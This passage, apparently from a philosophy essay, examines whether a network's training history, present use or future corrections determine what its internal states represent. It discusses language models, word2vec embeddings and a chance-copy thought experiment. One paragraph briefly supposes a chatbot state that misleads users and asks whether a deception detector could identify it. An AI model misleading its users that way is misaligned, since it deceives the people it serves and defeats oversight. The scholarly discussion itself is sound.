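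The frog's problem is harder to solve this way. The program records how much each photograph changed a weight, but it does not sort the photographs into kinds. A researcher decided to group 60 of them as cats. If all 60 also show whiskers and fur, whiskers and fur account for the same 1.2. Unusual photographs can distinguish some of these descriptions, but only if they are in the training set. If two properties always occurred together in training, even a complete record would attribute the same change to both.

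## Does the training history settle what a network's states represent?

In a language model's training text, a fact and the usual way of writing about it nearly always occur together. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and "Warsaw" is also the word that usually follows "The capital of Poland is". A state that helps the model produce this word might therefore represent a fact about Poland or only a pattern in sentences. Much recent philosophical work on language models asks which it is, and the question is a good test of how far training history can determine what a state represents.

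### Selected for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network's states can represent the world. According to the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in February 2026, a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. They hold that a model can meet both conditions without a camera or a body.

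Text can carry information about the world indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing depend on the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and instruments. But they accept that language models, unlike animals, depend entirely on such indirect routes. The link between text and the world is also loose, because people often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary.

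The selection condition is harder to meet. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token and does not directly reward true statements. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning for factual accuracy. A state meets the condition if it persists through this fine-tuning because its information about rain helps the model give true answers about rain. They are more tentative about pre-training alone, where their argument works best for domains with strict rules. For example, a model that learns only to predict moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because the legal moves depend on them. Researchers have found such states and shown that they affect the model's output.

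Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023), which is about whether language models could possess concepts, also takes this approach, as does the paper by Goldstein and Levinstein. On all these accounts, learning can determine what a network's states represent, as natural selection does for the frog's.

However, a state may survive a short fine-tuning stage merely because nothing disturbed it, and that does not count as selection. To show that a state meets the selection condition, researchers would need evidence that fine-tuning would have changed it if it had carried different information.

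The two conditions, which Coelho Mollo and Millière use to show that a state can be about the world at all, also leave open how many contents a polysemantic unit has. Suppose that 10 of every 100 photographs show a cat, another 10 show a car, and a unit is active for exactly these 20. When the unit is active, the probability of a cat rises from 10 to 50 per cent, as does the probability of a car, and the probability of "cat or car" rises from 20 to 100 per cent. The unit therefore carries information about all three. If training strengthened its connections because of both cats and cars, the selection condition is compatible with the unit having the single content "cat or car" or two separate contents, "cat" and "car".

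### Likely, believed or true

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that finished training before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is right if the model's task is to predict what people are likely to write, but wrong if its task is to name the capital.

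Williams uses the training history to decide which task a model has. Pre-training compares the model's output with the actual next token, so it does not penalise false statements that people often make. In fine-tuning with human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training. If the raters prefer true answers, truth has helped to shape the model's behaviour. Williams concludes that a fine-tuned model can have the task of answering truthfully, while a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text.

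*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. We can extend Williams's example to separate beliefs from facts, because raters who have not heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw".

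| The model's answer | If the standard is likely text | If the standard is what raters believe | If the standard is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw", today | correct | correct | correct |
| "Warsaw", after the unreported move | correct | correct | error |
| A popular myth that the raters know to be false | correct | error | error |

The comparison with the frog supports the workshop paper up to a point. A fly feeds the frog whatever anyone believes about the fly, but in this kind of fine-tuning the weights change according to the ratings, and the ratings depend on what the raters believe. Given a rater's beliefs, the facts make no further difference to the rating. But careful raters mostly believe what is true, which helps to explain why their ratings can make a model more accurate. "What people believe" and "what is true" are therefore related much like "small dark thing" and "fly".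 Both help to explain why the state survived, and the training history does not settle which one the state represents.

Other kinds of training could remove the raters from this chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that control robots and learn from images, language and records of movement together. If the training signal depended on whether a robot had actually picked up a cup, a false belief about the cup would not improve the score. There would then be a stronger case that the state represents the cup itself, although it could still represent "cup-shaped thing" rather than "cup".

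### When does a model use a correspondence?

Williams's account of content relies on structural correspondence, which Shea also uses. In a structural correspondence, relations between internal states match relations between things, as on a map. In rats, for example, certain brain cells are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Several models of route-planning suggest that rats use this correspondence to find short routes.

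Such correspondences are very common, so finding one proves little. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relation between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one outside. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain varied slightly in colour, and their order from light to dark happened to match the order of some events. No process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the shades would not represent anything.

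Williams finds some evidence of the first kind in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", certain layers added a list of numbers to the activations. Adding the same list when the model was about to answer "China" made it answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this is not the whole mechanism. Where it works, the best candidate for what represents "capital of" is a step from one point in activation space to another, and many units may contribute to that step.

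Evidence of the second kind is weaker. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true position, the models became much worse at naming its country, but pushing the activations towards it helped only slightly. Williams points out that these models had only been pre-trained, so he thinks the researchers should have measured whether the answers were likely rather than true. The researchers also didn't test any rival structure.

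He proposes an experiment to compare the two structures. Researchers would first adjust a layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and then adjust it to match the statistics of the words. The change that improved the model's performance more would indicate which correspondence the model uses. This only works if the two structures differ somewhere, and they probably do, since "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". A model that has only been pre-trained could still turn out to use real geography. For example, it might imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capital and then shifting to a wrong one.

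### Second-hand contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics outside the conditions in which it works. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its success depends on the same world it represents. Training evaluates a language model on text. When raters prefer accurate answers, their contact with the world guides the training, but the model is connected to the world only through them. The frog's neurons also stop responding when the fly leaves, whereas real fires are at most distant causes of a model's weights and do not switch its states on and off.

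Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon form new associations with words such as "outside", "heavy" and "storm", because they live in low gravity and would die without an airlock. The model, trained only on text from Earth, still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. It will change only after someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

This shows that the model is out of date, but an outdated state can still have content. A frog on Mars would presumably snap at drifting specks of dust, and according to teleosemantics its state would still have the content that selection on Earth had fixed. It also doesn't seem decisive that another party judges success. A handler rewards a sniffer dog for finding explosives, and the dog's state may represent explosives rather than the handler's opinion. However, the dog can smell the explosives, while a text-only model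 depends on what people write. The indirect link to the world is therefore the stronger part of Cojocariu's case.

Cojocariu also holds that organisms make contact with the world through experience, before language and without content, which is close to Hutto and Myin's view. Anyone who accepts this view will not expect a better record of training to reveal what a unit represents.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position. If a language model's states refer to things at all, their reference is derivative. Things in the world shape what people do, this shapes how they speak and write, and their texts shape the model's weights. Derivative content can be quite definite, as it is for a road sign, because drivers follow a convention about what the sign means. No such convention covers a unit in the middle of a network.

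### The content of a word's numbers

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses word2vec, a simpler system that learns only about text. This 2013 algorithm gives each word an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words and their typical neighbours can be predicted from each other. The abstract for a talk at Umeå University presents word2vec as a starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models because it involves no fine-tuning.

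Mallory uses a consumer-based theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe a situation and direct a response. For example, a beaver's splash indicates danger and makes other beavers dive. On Mallory's account, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears, so the embedding for "cat" represents facts about the word "cat", not about cats.

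Mallory also separates the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. These features must be parts or aspects of the embedding, not properties of an input, because they have contents of their own. A simplified version of word2vec illustrates why the distinction matters. Each word has two lists of two numbers, one for when it is the main word and one for when it is a neighbour. To score a main word and a neighbour, the program multiplies the matching numbers in their lists and adds the products. A higher score means the two words are more likely to occur together.

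| List | Original numbers | After a rotation by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" as the main word | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| "purr" as a neighbour | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "vet" as a neighbour | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Score for "cat" and "purr" | 2 | 2 |
| Score for "cat" and "vet" | 3 | 3 |

The rotation changes the numbers in every embedding but leaves all the scores the same. If the embedding for "cat" represents which words occur near "cat", it still does so after the rotation, even though its first number has changed from 2 to −1. Training on these scores can therefore give content to the whole embedding without giving content to each number, so here, too, the training history supports assigning content to a pattern rather than to a single unit.

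Mallory also argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations between what they represent. In an early language model, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". On Mallory's reading, this step would represent a change in the words that appear near a word, perhaps from "he" to "she", rather than a change from male to female rulers.

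### Functions from use

A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper asked what training adds to human judgement. Engineers also adjust simple control devices until the devices' states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people decide what counts as success. Perhaps these people's purposes directly determine what the states represent.

Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of an opaque network get no functions from its designers' intentions. Engineers can intend a network to sort photographs, but they usually have no idea how its parts do so. Nobody intended unit 55 to detect cats, since nobody knew what it would do until after training.

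*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete. This concrete resists seawater because some of its minerals form small plates that stop cracks from spreading. The Romans could not have known about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. The abstract argues that the minerals had the function of forming plates because forming them was how the minerals served this purpose.

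The abstract defines "deployment functions" for networks in the same way. A network has the function of doing *X* if people design, deploy or use it to do *X*, whatever its training rewarded. A part has the function of doing *F* if it contributes to the network's function by doing *F*. If the part fails to do *F*, it malfunctions, and if *F* is carrying information about something, the failure can be a misrepresentation. According to the abstract, this approach has an advantage over relying on training history because interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people give it now, which may differ from the tasks it was trained on.

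The proposal has difficulty with states that serve nobody's purpose. If a state in a chatbot makes the chatbot mislead its users, but nobody designed it or uses it for that, then misleading people is not one of the state's functions. The proposal therefore does not give the state the content an engineer would need to build a deception alarm. A training history might, for example if raters had unknowingly rewarded misleading answers.

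### Content from future corrections

On Cameron Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state's content depends on what future error correction would move the state towards, rather than on past selection. When Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, she may look again, notice her mistake and become less likely to repeat it. Correction would move her state towards occurring only for cats, so it represents cats, even if small foxes have often caused it.

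This resembles gradient descent, but Joan can notice her own mistake. A trained image classifier normally has fixed weights and no way to check its answers. To apply the theory to such a network, we have to decide which corrections count, including ones that nobody will ever make.

### A copy that arose by chance

The theories disagree about two imaginary cases. In one, a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match every weight of a trained network. In the other, the invented circuit with the shared unit *h* has been trained to recognise both cats and cars, but an animal shelter now uses it to spot cats and ignores the car output.

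| What fixes content | Does the chance copy have content? | What does *h* represent at the shelter? |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | No | "Cat or car", or two separate contents |
| Present use | Yes, once someone uses it | "Cat" |
| Future corrections | Yes, if the same corrections would follow | "Cat" or "cat or car", depending on the corrections |
| Contribution to a present ability | Yes | "Cat or car" if the ability is sorting, "cat" if it is spotting cats |

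The last row covers functions like those in Heemskerk's account. A view like Cojocariu's would deny content in both cases.

The chance copy is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, whom lightning creates in a swamp as an exact duplicate of a person. The copy gives the same answers as the original, and every intervention has the same effect on both. If content requires a training history, the original can misrepresent a photograph, but the copy represents nothing. This result follows from Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition and from Mallory's theory. It also follows from Williams's account, because the copy has all the same correspondences but no past that would give it a task. An engineer who mixed up the two files could not find out by experimenting on them which one contained representations.

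Content is meant to help explain how a network sorts photographs, and whatever explanation works for the original seems to work equally well for the copy. A defender can point out that a piece of paper that looked exactly like a banknote by chance would not be money, but nobody uses a banknote's status as money to explain how the paper folds or burns.

Landau and Keren report Shea's answer to Swampman, which is that a new duplicate has no settled content at first but can acquire some as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. For a copied network that already performs well, feedback might only maintain the weights against decay, and a copy with fixed weights would receive no feedback. However, Shea also counts a contribution to a system's own persistence as a source of functions, so a copy that a company kept because it sorted photographs well might acquire functions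 that way. This would favour the whole network and would not separate useful units from useless ones.

It is also unclear what changes when the copy acquires content if its weights stay the same. Wu (2026) raises a general form of this difficulty in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain how systems represent by assuming, at some step, a system already organised to represent. If Wu is right, a training history might determine which content a state has without explaining how the network came to represent anything.

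### A unit with one job left

At the shelter, the circuit's weights are the same, and *h* still responds to both cats and cars. Its training history is also the same, so it keeps its functions for both. This is true even on a theory that counts only recent selection, until someone trains the circuit again. When a dog beside a car sets off the alarm, *h* is correct about the car, although nobody at the shelter cares about cars. The history allows us to describe the case that way, or to treat the two functions as two contents and say that *h* is also wrong about a cat.

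Deployment functions give *h* the single content "cat", because only its response to cats helps the shelter. The alarm on the dog beside the car is then partly *h*'s error. But this content depends on the customer. A garage could use an identical circuit to spot cars, and its *h* would represent cars. If the shelter and the garage shared one running copy, *h* would have both functions again, even for the same photograph. Every ordinary response to a car would also become an error when the shelter took over, even though the cat output was still correct.

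Present use does not solve the frog's problem either. The shelter wants to find cats and not furry cushions, so the purpose of the whole circuit is to find cats. But *h* might contribute by responding to cats or by responding to a cat-like texture. Both descriptions are accurate in ordinary photographs, so the circuit's purpose does not determine whether *h* represents cats or the texture.

On Buckner's theory, what *h* represents depends on how its responses would change if the shelter corrected the circuit's mistakes. A car on its own causes no error, so nothing would reduce *h*'s response to cars, but a dog beside a car causes a false alarm. Repeatedly correcting such false alarms would tend to reduce the response to cars, because the shelter has no use for it. So *h* represents "cat" if the corrections include enough photographs of dogs beside cars, but may represent "cat or car" if they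 do not.

Weight decay would complicate this further. If each pass through the photographs shrank the weights by 1 per cent and nothing restored *h*'s connection to cars, about 37 per cent of the connection would remain after 100 passes and 5 per cent after 300. The response to cars would fade even though it never caused an error, so it is debatable whether this counts as correction. Two engineers who planned to retrain the same circuit differently could therefore disagree about what *h* represents now, even if each was right about what their own corrections would do.
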